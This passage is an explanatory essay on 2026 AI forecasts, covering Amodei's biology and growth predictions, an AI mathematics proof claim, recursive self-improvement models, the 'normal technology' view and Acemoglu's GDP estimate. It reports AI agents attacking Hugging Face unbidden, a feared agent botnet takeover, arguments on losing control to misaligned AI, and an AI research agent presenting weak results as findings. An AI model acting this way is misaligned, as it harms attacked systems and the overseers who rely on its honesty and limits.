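| Missing data | Physicists lack the accelerator data to choose between theories | AI helps build better instruments |
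| Complexity | Nobody can predict chaotic systems far ahead | Better measurement helps in biology, but chaos remains |
| Human institutions | Trial rules, habits and governments change slowly | Better trial systems, or places with less bureaucracy |
| Physical law | Nothing travels faster than light | It does not bend |

On this argument, the limits would hold AI back heavily at first, and later AI would increasingly find ways around them. But the workarounds face the same limits. A new accelerator takes years to build, and a government that is slow to approve drugs may also be slow to reform its approval process. Amodei's forecast requires AI to get around most of these limits within a decade.

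### Why biology could go ten times as fast

Amodei, who trained as a biologist, estimated that more than half of all progress in biology comes from a very small number of major discoveries, perhaps one a year. Many of these are tools for measuring living things or changing them precisely, such as genome sequencing and the gene-editing technique CRISPR. He guessed that enough additional talent could increase the rate of such discoveries at least tenfold.

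He concluded from several observations that talent was the scarce input. The same researchers often make more than one of these discoveries, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many of the discoveries could also have come earlier. Scientists had known since the 1980s that CRISPR was part of the bacterial immune system, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. Successful projects often began with little money. Many of the discoveries also do not depend on one another, so AI could pursue them at the same time. He offered AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, as proof of principle, though in a narrow field.

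This evidence comes only from ideas that worked. Scientists must also have made many clever connections between known facts that led nowhere, and the history of CRISPR can't show how common those are. Researchers who make several discoveries may owe some of their success to better laboratories. If major discoveries account for half of progress and come ten times as often, while the other half continues at its old pace, biology as a whole advances only 5.5 times as fast. Amodei gets a tenfold speedup by assuming that nearly everything else in biology and medicine follows from the major discoveries.

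He expected this "compressed 21st century" to bring reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infectious diseases, prevention of Alzheimer's, cures for most mental illness and perhaps a human lifespan of 150. He noted that life expectancy had already risen from about 40 to 75 in the 20th century. But he acknowledged that much of that gain came from preventing deaths in childhood, and that the next doubling would require slowing ageing.

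His forecast for cancer goes further than his own rule implies. He wrote that death rates had been falling by about 2 percent a year, and that reductions of 95 percent or more seemed possible. At 2 percent a year, the death rate would fall by 64 percent in 50 years, the lower end of his range, and by 87 percent in a century. A 95 percent reduction would take almost 150 years.

In February 2026 Amodei also predicted that the economy would grow by 10 to 15 percent a year. The long-run US trend is 2 percent, so each year would bring roughly five to seven years of normal growth. This is a smaller acceleration than he predicted for biology, which makes sense if much of the economy consists of work that intelligence can't speed up. After 15 years at the higher rate, people would be about eight times as rich. Moll and Imas consider double-digit growth extremely unlikely. Hassabis is closer to Amodei.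 He has suggested that AI could have ten times the effect of the Industrial Revolution at perhaps ten times the speed.

### What AI did in mathematics and research in 2026

Amodei's definition of powerful AI includes proving unsolved mathematical theorems. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI claimed in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that an unreleased system had solved one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had not known whether smooth motion in three dimensions could break down, with speeds growing without limit.

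OpenAI's system produced a proof that it can. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) describes a construction in which a smooth force acts on a fluid at rest. A vortex then spirals inward and stretches, spinning ever faster as its core shrinks, while the fluid's energy stays finite. OpenAI had given the model all six remaining Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said he and his colleagues "didn't expect it to solve any".

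According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, about 10,000 copies of the model exchanged 2.7 million messages while working on the problem. Another model then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. This is strong evidence that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the problem the institute posed.

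Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) treated the problem as solved but noted that the result was controversial. International Business Times reported that nobody had independently verified the proof. The institute will not decide soon, because it considers awarding a prize only after a solution has spent at least two years in a qualifying publication and mathematicians generally accept it, according to NDTV Profit's *$1 Million Math Mystery Solved By 10,000 AI Agents In 88 Hours?* OpenAI does not intend to claim the money.

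The controversy was over credit. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge had already spent almost a year on similar problems, partly using OpenAI's tool Codex. The Pioneer reported that Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether it had trained the model on their Codex sessions and received no answer. OpenAI said that its researchers and agents had not seen the pair's work before its release, but that it could not rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. The dispute affects how much of the idea can be credited to the AI, but not whether the proof is correct.

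In October OpenAI published 722 more mathematics manuscripts from the same model. Many came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the results without them could contain errors. The number of manuscripts is weak evidence of their importance, but if most of them are correct, the Navier–Stokes proof was not a lucky exception.

AI did much worse at research that a computer can't check. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on the central questions of two unpublished papers under submission to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, and computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the agent's work as if reviewing it for the conference.

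The agent did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. It proposed directions similar to the authors' own, then tested them on small datasets, some of them artificial, and presented weak negative results as findings. It gave up its most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and spent less than half its budget for using the model. When AI reviewers criticised the research design, it added caveats instead of changing the design. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures.

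These failures matter for Amodei's forecast because he pictured AI as a "virtual biologist" that would choose and direct experiments, as a professor directs graduate students, rather than as a tool for analysing data. That job depends on recognising a bad research design and starting again, which these agents could not do. However, two papers are a small sample, the graders knew that an AI had written them, and developers have released stronger models since.

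### From proofs to patients

Almost none of the limits on Amodei's list apply to mathematics. A proof needs no cells, patients or permission, and a computer can check it within hours using software such as Lean. Medical research depends on all three, and no similar software can check its results. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve AI, from "broad" ones, which affect the wider economy. They think rapid progress is more likely to come first in work that is easy to verify, such as software, games and mathematics. AI could then solve old mathematical problems while progress remained slow in fields where results are harder to verify.

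In September 2026, Anthropic said Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. A research group in Copenhagen replied that it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. If so, Claude may have contributed much less than the announcement suggested. Even an undisputed enzyme discovery would be an early step towards a treatment, which would still need years of trials.

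Amodei argued that clinical trials are slow mainly because most new drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months and has serious side effects, so researchers need a very large trial to tell whether it is worth taking. The number of patients needed falls roughly with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug with five times the effect needs about one twenty-fifth as many. Regulators approved mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in nine months, and Amodei thought two months would have been enough. He reasoned that if AI produced drugs that worked as well as those vaccines, each could take about a year from start to finish, and researchers could test many at once.

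The vaccines are an unusually favourable example, because a pandemic exposes volunteers to infection quickly. A trial of a drug to prevent Alzheimer's has to wait until some untreated people fall ill, however well the drug works. Amodei recognised a similar problem with ageing, which takes decades, and hoped for reliable biomarkers, signs in the body that would show early whether a treatment was working. But researchers first have to show that a biomarker predicts how long people live, which can also take years unless older medical records already provide the evidence. Progress in mathematics makes the discoveries more plausible, but it doesn't shorten the wait for this evidence. Ten years might therefore be enough for AI to find treatments for slow diseases but not to prove that they work.

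### When AI research speeds itself up

Amodei's forecast assumes that powerful AI arrives. It could arrive sooner if AI helps to build better AI, a research feedback loop that OpenAI described in 2023. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Cunningham and colleagues show that it might not, because each improvement also uses up some of the easier ideas, so AI could do all the research and still make slower and slower progress.

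In their model, algorithmic efficiency measures how little computing power a developer needs to train a model of a given ability. If efficiency doubles, the developer needs half as much. Higher efficiency affects the next round of research in two ways. It changes how hard further improvements are to find, and it makes AI more capable, which helps researchers find them. The model expresses each effect as an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 percent. The total is

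loop strength = effect of existing efficiency on new improvements + (effect of efficiency on AI capability × effect of AI capability on new improvements).

If the total is below one, growth slows unless people add more researchers or computing power. If it is exactly one, growth continues at a steady percentage rate, and if it is above one, growth accelerates by itself. With a total of 0.8, researchers find improvements 1.74 times as fast after efficiency doubles, but the next doubling requires twice as much improvement, so it takes longer than the last. With a total of 1.2, they find improvements 2.3 times as fast, so the next doubling takes less time.

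A loop can also start above one and weaken. AI might improve one part of the software quickly while another part, which it can't improve, comes to use most of the computing power. Some parts can also improve only so much. A program that already uses half of a chip's potential can become at most twice as efficient. Researchers may also run short of computing power for experiments. Experiments used about 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, and final training runs used the rest. Shortages of good data or human judgement could also weaken the loop.

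*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also considers the delay between an improvement in AI and the faster research that results. A developer has to train the new model, test it and learn to use it before it can speed up research. If this delay is long, the effects of even a strong feedback loop can take a while to appear.

### How strong the loop is

Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines AI systems' results on many tests into one scale. They calculated that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Anthropic's staff reported that a Claude model released in 2026 made them about four times as productive. Over the 16 points separating Claude models of early 2025 and 2026, that is about 9 percent a point, which is below the threshold.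 Meeting it would have required productivity to rise more than ninefold.

The loop therefore appeared too weak. Cunningham and colleagues thought even 9 percent was probably an overestimate because it relied on employees' own impressions, but they believed the figure was rising. An average over more than a year could hide a recent increase, and in July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

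The 15 percent threshold is uncertain. It is based on algorithmic efficiency tripling every year, a 2024 estimate that covers only the first stage of training. A newer estimate for the whole process, which Cunningham and colleagues cite but did not use in this calculation, is tenfold a year. Using it and changing nothing else lowers the threshold to about 7 percent, below the 9 percent they calculated. Research effort may also have grown faster than they assumed, which would raise the threshold again. The calculation shows what companies need to measure, but it can't rule out that the loop is already accelerating.

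Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, as rated by Anthropic's own models. It also found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress. The two findings are consistent, because if Claude finished 26 percent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace this way, Claude would have to do half the work instantly.

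The percentage could rise quickly, however. In another paper that month, more than 20 researchers described tentative extrapolations in which AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested could not complete six-day projects to a publishable standard, so AI would need much better research judgement within about two years for these extrapolations to hold.

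### Why the same belief led to a warning

Amodei's optimistic forecast and his later warnings are about the same kind of AI. *The Adolescence of Technology*, his January 2026 essay on risk, repeats the definition of powerful AI he used in 2024. A system that can design drugs at many times human speed could also design weapons or break into computer networks.

The danger may also arrive before the benefits, because the human institutions on Amodei's list slow down cures more than they slow down cyberattacks. In 2024 he wrote that an aligned AI would not want to break laws or harm people to get results faster. A misaligned AI would not have that reason to hold back, and it could attack computer networks without the clinical trials and regulatory approval that cures need. It still could not break physical laws or make cells grow faster.

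By June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei was comparing political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello. His 2024 essay had described slow institutions mainly as delaying the benefits of AI, but he now described them as delaying protection against it too.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called in September for companies to improve AI more slowly. He was no less optimistic about medicine, writing that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. In 2024 he had counted those years from the arrival of powerful AI, so counting them from 2026 suggests that he thought powerful AI was very close.

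He gave two reasons for slowing down. First, he wrote that AI had advanced "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI, and that this feedback loop could outrun people's ability to understand and control AI. Second, OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July without being instructed to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of more capable agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

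Amodei's claim about speed goes further than the published evidence. Anthropic found no sustained doubling, and Cunningham and colleagues estimated that the loop was probably too weak to sustain itself. Amodei could still be right if the acceleration is very recent or if he has seen unpublished results. His case for caution doesn't depend entirely on acceleration, since even a steady pace can be too fast if safety research is slower.

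Amodei thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the AI of the time was too weak for researchers to learn much from it about controlling stronger systems. He believed that one or two extra years with the models of 2026 could greatly reduce the risk. He wanted independent evaluators to work inside AI companies. He also wanted companies in democracies to agree on common standards and limits, and governments to seek agreement with authoritarian states. Altman agreed that a slowdown was needed, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

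*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation on 30 November that would include a speed limit on AI improving AI. As a first step, Anthropic promised to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to improve later ones, which would slightly lengthen the delay in the feedback loop. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that Amodei wanted the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic's shares were up about 8 percent in early trading after the announcement. Amodei has a financial interest in people believing that AI is powerful and that Anthropic is careful, which is a reason to check his forecasts but doesn't show that they are wrong.

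### The case that losing control matters most

Some of Amodei's critics share his belief that AI will have enormous effects but think he is far too calm about them. They think AGI matters most because people could permanently lose control of the future to it. People can try again after a disappointing drug or a decade of slow growth, but if a misaligned superintelligence took control, they might never be able to correct the mistake. Any later cures or wealth would then depend on the AI. On this view, even a modest probability of losing control matters more than whether growth is 2 percent or 15 percent.

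Amodei accepts that the danger exists but thinks developers and governments can make it "very small" with the right choices. He rejected the idea that building AI carries a fixed chance of disaster. He considered a pause neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because the benefits are so large. But he said Anthropic would stop if it ever concluded that nobody could build AI safely.

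Lifland (2026), who works at the AI Futures Project, disagreed in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* about how much time safety would take. He did not believe researchers were only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence. He thought making the risk very small would require many years of slowdown. The United States is not many years ahead of China, so a slowdown that long would probably need an international agreement. He wanted AI research to pause as soon as possible while governments negotiated one. If negotiations failed and China was determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without falling behind.

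Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was harsher. He compared AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon. When Amodei first proposed slowing down, Häggström likened the proposal to braking to 50, which would not prevent a fall. After reading about the 14-day wait, he changed the reduced speed to 85.

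Evidence from 2026 supports parts of this case. AI agents carried out attacks that nobody had asked for, and AI already does some of the research that produces its successors. Neither fact shows that a more capable system would try to take permanent control, or that it would succeed. Agents that abandon an ambitious research project after ten hours seem far from able to run the world, but AI that excels at mathematics and hacking might become dangerous without first becoming a good scientist.

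Much of the disagreement depends on how long researchers need to learn to align superintelligence, which nobody has measured. If one or two years are enough, Amodei's plan could prevent disaster and delay the medical benefits only slightly. If it takes decades, the plan would fail, but if he is right about medicine, a pause long enough to succeed would also mean that more people die before a cure arrives, as his own father did a few years before his disease became curable.

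## Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that AGI is not a milestone

Amodei and the critics who find him too calm all expect powerful AI to change the world within years of its arrival. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect the change to take decades, however capable AI becomes. They published "AI as Normal Technology" on 15 April 2025 and "AGI is not a milestone" on 1 May. In the May essay, they argued that a company's announcement of AGI would give businesses and governments no reason to do anything differently.

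Narayanan and Kapoor still think AI is important. They compare it with electricity, and they expect that in the long run it could automate most cognitive tasks, as machines took over most physical ones. But they expect its effects to be slow even if capabilities rise fast. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), they wrote that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change how sympathetic people are to their view. Their forecast therefore has to be judged by how people and organisations use AI, not by test scores.

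### From a new method to reorganised work

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a presentation to a World Bank conference, Narayanan divided AI's path from the laboratory to the economy into four stages, each with limits on how fast it can proceed.

| Stage | Example | What limits the pace | How to measure progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| New method | Large language models | Researchers crowd into the same ideas | Benchmarks |
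| Product | An AI code editor | Capable systems are still unreliable | Studies of how much the product helps its users |
| Early adoption | People without training build simple apps | Users need time to learn, and mistakes can be dangerous | Surveys |
| Adaptation | Software tailored to each person | Organisations, laws and norms change slowly | Economic statistics |

A language model can pass the bar exam, but a lawyer's job isn't answering exam questions. A software company first has to turn the model into a research tool that doesn't invent court cases. Lawyers then have to learn what the tool does well and how to check it. The largest gains may come only after firms change how they train staff and charge clients, and after courts decide what they will accept. AI could speed up the programming, but a more capable model can't make a profession agree on new rules. Narayanan and Kapoor point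 out that air traffic control still uses mid-20th-century technology, although the problems caused by not modernising it have become obvious.

Slow adoption can also hold back invention. Narayanan argued that AI has learned what it can from the internet and now has to learn by doing, which it can do only where people use it. He gave the example of self-driving cars, which took decades.

Even wide adoption may bring smaller gains than people expect. Narayanan and Kapoor have repeatedly found that AI speeds up parts of a job that earlier software had already made fast, while regulation and other outside constraints hold back the slow parts. In competitive fields, the gains can also cancel out. If lawyers on both sides of a dispute use AI to write twice as many documents, neither side gains an advantage and the court has more to read.

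It is hard to dispute that these stages exist, but they don't by themselves imply that the whole sequence takes decades. Narayanan and Kapoor rely mostly on history for that claim.

### How factories adopted the electric motor

The economic historian Paul David (1990) used electrification to explain why a major new technology can take so long to raise productivity. He wrote that an observer in 1900 might have seen electric dynamos "everywhere but in the productivity statistics". In 1899, electric lighting had reached only 3 percent of American homes.

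| Year | Electric motors in the United States |
|---|---|
| 1883 | A factory probably uses one to drive machinery for the first time |
| 1886 | About 250 motors of a new, more reliable design are at work |
| 1899 | Under 5 percent of the power capacity driving factory machinery |
| 1919 | Just over 50 percent |
| 1929 | Nearly 80 percent |

At first, factory owners changed only the source of power. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes older factories in which one steam engine turned iron shafts along the ceilings, and belts carried the power down to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The whole system turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and one breakdown could stop the factory. Owners who bought early electric motors usually replaced the engine and kept the shafts and belts. In 1895 a single motor at a textile mill in Taftville,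 Connecticut, drove 1,200 looms this way.

The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor. They could then do without the shafts and the heavy walls that supported them, build on a single storey, and arrange machines in the order that materials passed through them. They could also alter one department without stopping the others. David and Wright calculated in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999) that total factor productivity in US manufacturing grew by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 percent a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 main branches of manufacturing, which suggests a shared cause rather than a few lucky inventions.

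Some causes of the delay may not apply to AI. Many owners had working steam-powered factories and would have lost money by replacing them early. Electricity also became much cheaper only after about 1914, when large regional power stations expanded. An AI system needs no new factory, and most customers already have the internet connection it requires. Like the old shafts in factories, old software, contracts and job descriptions can get in the way of new technology, but a firm can probably replace them faster than a building.

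The boom of the 1920s also had causes other than electricity. Mass immigration from Europe ended, and industrial workers' hourly wages, relative to prices, were 50 to 70 percent higher after 1920 than a decade earlier. Employers hired more carefully and kept workers longer. David and Wright think these changes combined with electrification to make the decade extraordinary. If they are right, even a complete reorganisation of work around AI might have a smaller effect under less favourable conditions.

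The economist Paul Krugman considers electrification a good example but gives equal weight to two later productivity booms. No radical new technology drove the great boom after the Second World War, and the boom that computers brought in the 1990s and 2000s ended disappointingly early. Even after a long wait, a technology's benefits may be small or short-lived.

### Why AGI would not be like a nuclear weapon

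Narayanan and Kapoor think people expect sudden effects from AGI partly because they liken it to a nuclear weapon. The Manhattan Project, the US programme that built the first atomic bombs, had a clear goal. An explosion proved that the weapon worked, and its use affected the war immediately and world politics for decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect no such moment of proof for AGI, because they think no particular level of capability has special significance. They also expect no immediate effect, because organisations would still need years to adapt.

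They also think nobody can identify AGI when a company first releases it. People care about AGI because of the effects they expect, but developers have to define it by a system's properties, and whether those properties lead to the effects depends on how people use the system. An engineer in 1900 could have measured a motor's power exactly without learning whether owners would rebuild their factories around it. On this view, people can judge whether a system was AGI only in hindsight. In their September guide, Narayanan and Kapoor suggested that people might not know even then.

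This argument depends partly on what AGI means. OpenAI's charter defines it by comparing a system's performance with people's, which researchers could in principle test before the system had changed anything. If people instead reserve the term for a system that has already transformed the economy, AGI has large effects by definition. The more useful claim is that no level of capability reliably brings rapid change, which researchers can test by looking at adoption.

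Narayanan and Kapoor separately distinguish capability from power when they discuss catastrophic risk. A system's power is what it can change in the world, which depends on both its abilities and its access to things like money, machines and computer networks. An AI system might plan bank transfers better than any person but could not move money without access to an account. They conclude that there is no critical point past which people cannot stay in control, because people can limit a system's power even as its capability grows.

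Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that the first country to build AGI would dominate the world. Hundreds of thousands of AI specialists work mostly in private companies, so methods spread between countries too quickly for any one country to keep its lead.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face complicates Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between capability and power. OpenAI's agents were capable enough to break in, and so gained power that nobody had chosen to give them. Better isolation might have stopped them, but if a system can break through the barriers around it, limiting its power becomes harder as its capability rises.

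### What the adoption figures measure

ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023 and 1.2 billion in September 2026. Adoption by American firms looks much slower. In the US Census Bureau's survey of businesses, about 18 percent of firms used AI in November 2025 and 22 percent in July 2026.

Both series can be right because they count different things. ChatGPT's total includes people worldwide who use it at least once a week for any purpose. Students who ask for help with an essay and employees who use ChatGPT without telling their employer add to that total but not to the Census figure. If 10,000 people at one company start using it, they add 10,000 users to ChatGPT's total but at most one firm to the Census figure.

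The share of firms that use AI can also be very different from the share of workers those firms employ. Suppose an economy has ten firms with 500 workers each and 90 firms with five workers each. If all the large firms and 12 of the small ones use AI, then 22 percent of firms use it, and those firms employ 93 percent of workers. If 22 small firms and no large ones use it, the share of firms is still 22 percent, but those firms employ only 2 percent of workers.

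Neither series measures how much people use AI or whether they have reorganised their work around it. Narayanan's World Bank presentation included an estimate that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. These figures are compatible, since 40 percent of workers each using AI for an hour and a half in a 40-hour week would account for 1.5 percent of all hours. The estimate is more than a year old, so the share may have risen considerably.

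Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* concludes that AI is spreading faster than most technologies in history, and notes that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, years sooner than Instagram or Netflix. Narayanan and Kapoor object to this comparison because people have little reason to join a social network before their friends do, and Netflix required a subscription and launched with a limited selection. They also distinguish deployment, which gives people access to a new capability, from diffusion, which requires people to use it productively. Two months was too short for most people to change how they worked.

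Narayanan and Kapoor also pointed out that ChatGPT took about another year to grow from 100 million to 200 million users, which they saw as a sign that it had run out of curious early adopters. The slowdown did not last, and the total has since risen sixfold.

One of their examples is ChatGPT's "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering. Almost a year after OpenAI released them, fewer than 1 percent of users tried them on any given day. Their use rose sharply after OpenAI released GPT-5, which chose automatically when to use them. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that good products matter as well as capable models. But it also shows that a developer can sometimes remove an obstacle for hundreds of millions of people at once, which no manufacturer of electric motors could do.

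Firms seem to be adopting AI faster than factories adopted motors. If the Census figure keeps rising by half a percentage point a month, half of American firms will use AI by early 2031, a little over eight years after ChatGPT appeared. If it instead keeps growing at the same percentage rate, that will happen in 2029. Motors took about 36 years after their first use in a factory to provide half of the power for machinery. However, the electricity figure measures how much of the work motors could drive, while a firm can count as an AI user even if it uses AI very little. A count of firms with at least one motor, taken four years after motors entered factories, might also have made electrification look more advanced than it was.

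### When AI can do the whole job

The best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that AGI could do much of the adapting itself. Owners and engineers had to redesign factories for electric motors because the motors couldn't do it. But if an AI system could take over an entire office job, using the same email, documents and video calls as the person it replaced, the employer would not have to split the job into tasks that suited the AI. If the system could also learn on the job, it would pick up the firm's habits as a new employee does. It could then design better procedures, write the software they required and train the remaining staff.

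New firms could also spread the technology even if established ones resisted it. In the 1920s, many manufacturers got the full benefit of electricity by building new factories, which took time and capital. A start-up that used AI for most of its work would have no old procedures to replace and could add AI workers as fast as it could pay for computing. Established firms might then have to change quickly or lose customers.

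This would probably not remove every delay. A regulator could still require a licensed professional to approve a decision, customers might want a person to hold responsible, and factories and power lines would still take time to build. The reply also depends on abilities that AI has not yet shown reliably. But electrification may still be a poor guide to AGI, because electricity was adopted slowly while people worked out how to use it, and AGI might be able to do that work for them.

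### The exchange with the authors of *AI 2027*

In April 2025, two weeks before "AI as Normal Technology" appeared, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Scott Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which companies automate AI research and then build superintelligence. *Lab vs. Life* explains that superintelligence in this scenario emerges in a laboratory, in relative isolation. Narayanan and Kapoor instead expect progress to depend on repeated feedback between research and everyday use.

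Alexander responded with an essay, "AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology". He was surprised that Narayanan and Kapoor barely discussed the research feedback loop, often called recursive self-improvement. They answered that an AI system couldn't remove obstacles outside itself by improving its own design. A better model would still have to wait for real-world data, for example, or for a government to change a law. They added in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if anyone achieved recursive self-improvement.

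Narayanan and Kapoor also disagreed with Alexander about how far AI could surpass people. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections, because people with good data and fairly simple tools can already predict most of what is predictable. Alexander replied that evolution had never selected people for accurate forecasting, so there was no reason to think people were near the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor thought he had missed their point, because they count tools, including AI, as part of human ability. This makes their prediction harder to test, since any improvement in AI could also improve the human team.

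Narayanan and Kapoor later joined the *AI 2027* group in writing down where they agreed, in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk on 12 November 2025. They defined "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt, work autonomously and coordinate at least as well as the best people. It could do virtually everything people can do, but faster and more cheaply. The *AI 2027* group accepted that before strong AGI, AI would be a normal technology. It would spread gradually, and people would usually move to other tasks when AI took over theirs. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that if strong AGI arrived and spread within the next decade, the result would not be normal, because such a system would also be better than people at moving to new tasks.

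This is a large concession to the argument that AGI could adapt itself to the workplace. Narayanan and Kapoor still think that companies won't build strong AGI in a laboratory, for instance by making language models larger. They expect it to require a feedback loop with the real world, which would slow its development. The disagreement is therefore more about how quickly companies could build strong AGI than about how quickly people would adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that their framework would have failed or stopped being useful if a laboratory did build strong AGI soon.

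The groups made similar predictions for the next few years. Both expected AI to match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks, possibly by 2027 or 2028, but no one in either group would be especially surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029. Both also expected the world in early 2029 to look basically as it did in 2025, with people still doing most work. This limits what the adoption figures can settle, because both groups can say they expected a world where 22 percent of firms use AI and most work continues as before.

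A better test might be whether AI can learn unfamiliar work without special preparation. According to a commenter in *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, Narayanan would significantly change his view if a fairly general personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025–26. Altman was still handling his own emails in August 2026, but perhaps only out of habit, so an independent trial with ordinary users would be better evidence.

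### How Narayanan and Kapoor extended the argument in 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor still held their position in 2026. In June they applied it to software development, where AI was especially capable and regulation was light. *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) compared the job to a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich", in which people decide what to build, write the code, and make sure the result works for those who need it. They argued that AI shortens the middle part, but that the other two are hard to automate for reasons that better capabilities alone will not overcome.

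Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that the evidence was already strong enough to reject the idea that mass layoffs would follow once AI crossed some threshold. They also argued that most other professions would probably be even better protected than software, because regulation shields them more (quoted in Willison, 2026).

This is a stronger claim than their 2025 one. Slow diffusion implies that AI may take decades to transform a profession, while the "won't" in the June title suggests that people will keep some work even after AI has spread. The sandwich also fits the experiment by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, whose AI agents handled the engineering but chose poor research designs. But the experiment and the record of software jobs both involve AI systems that are much better at carrying out work than at deciding what to do. So neither can show that people would still do the deciding and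 delivering if AI became as good at them as it is at writing code.

Narayanan sounded less certain in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a 2026 keynote. He said that the public tends to misread rising benchmark scores as a sign that AI agents will soon take everyone's job, then added, "Maybe that will happen." His research group was trying to measure what matters besides capability when people deploy AI, so that tests would better indicate its effects.

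## Daron Acemoglu's estimate of about one percent more GDP in ten years

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the economy slowly, but they don't estimate how much it will add to output in a particular decade. Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, calculated in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* that AI would make the US economy about 1 percent larger after ten years than it would otherwise have been. The article appeared online in 2024 and in the journal *Economic Policy* in 2025.

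Acemoglu's estimate is far below the forecasts he was answering. In 2023 the bank Goldman Sachs predicted that AI would raise world GDP by 7 percent and add 1.5 percentage points a year to US productivity growth over ten years. The consultancy McKinsey estimated that AI and other automation could add 1.5 to 3.4 percentage points a year to growth in advanced economies.

### Hulten's theorem

Acemoglu treats the economy as a long list of tasks. AI can take over a task or help the person who does it, and in either case the gain in output depends on how much cheaper the task becomes. Hulten's theorem, which the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978, converts these savings into a gain for the whole economy:

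growth of TFP ≈ share of GDP affected × average cost saving in that share.

Suppose bookkeeping makes up 2 percent of GDP and new software makes it 10 percent cheaper. The economy can then produce everything it did before with 0.2 percent fewer resources, so TFP rises by about 0.2 percent. Anyone who uses the theorem to predict a large gain has to identify either a large part of the economy that AI will affect or very large savings.

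Acemoglu's calculation has three steps:

share affected = 20% exposed to AI × 23% of that profitable within ten years = 4.6%

average cost saving = 27% of labour costs × labour's 53.5% share of all costs = 14.4%

gain in TFP = 4.6% × 14.4% = 0.66% over ten years.

Some older articles give 0.71 percent, the figure in the April 2024 draft, which Marginal Revolution quoted in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). Using a labour share of 57 percent instead of 53.5 percent produces that figure.

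### Where the inputs come from

The 20 percent comes from Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who had GPT-4 rate 19,265 work tasks by how much of the task AI could do. Acemoglu counted only tasks rated above 50 percent, then weighted occupations by their share of US wages. A task that AI can half complete therefore counts as zero, even though using AI for that half might save a worker much time. The ratings allowed for software that developers might build on existing language models. Acemoglu left out a more aggressive measure of what such software could ultimately do, because he thought it too speculative for the near future.

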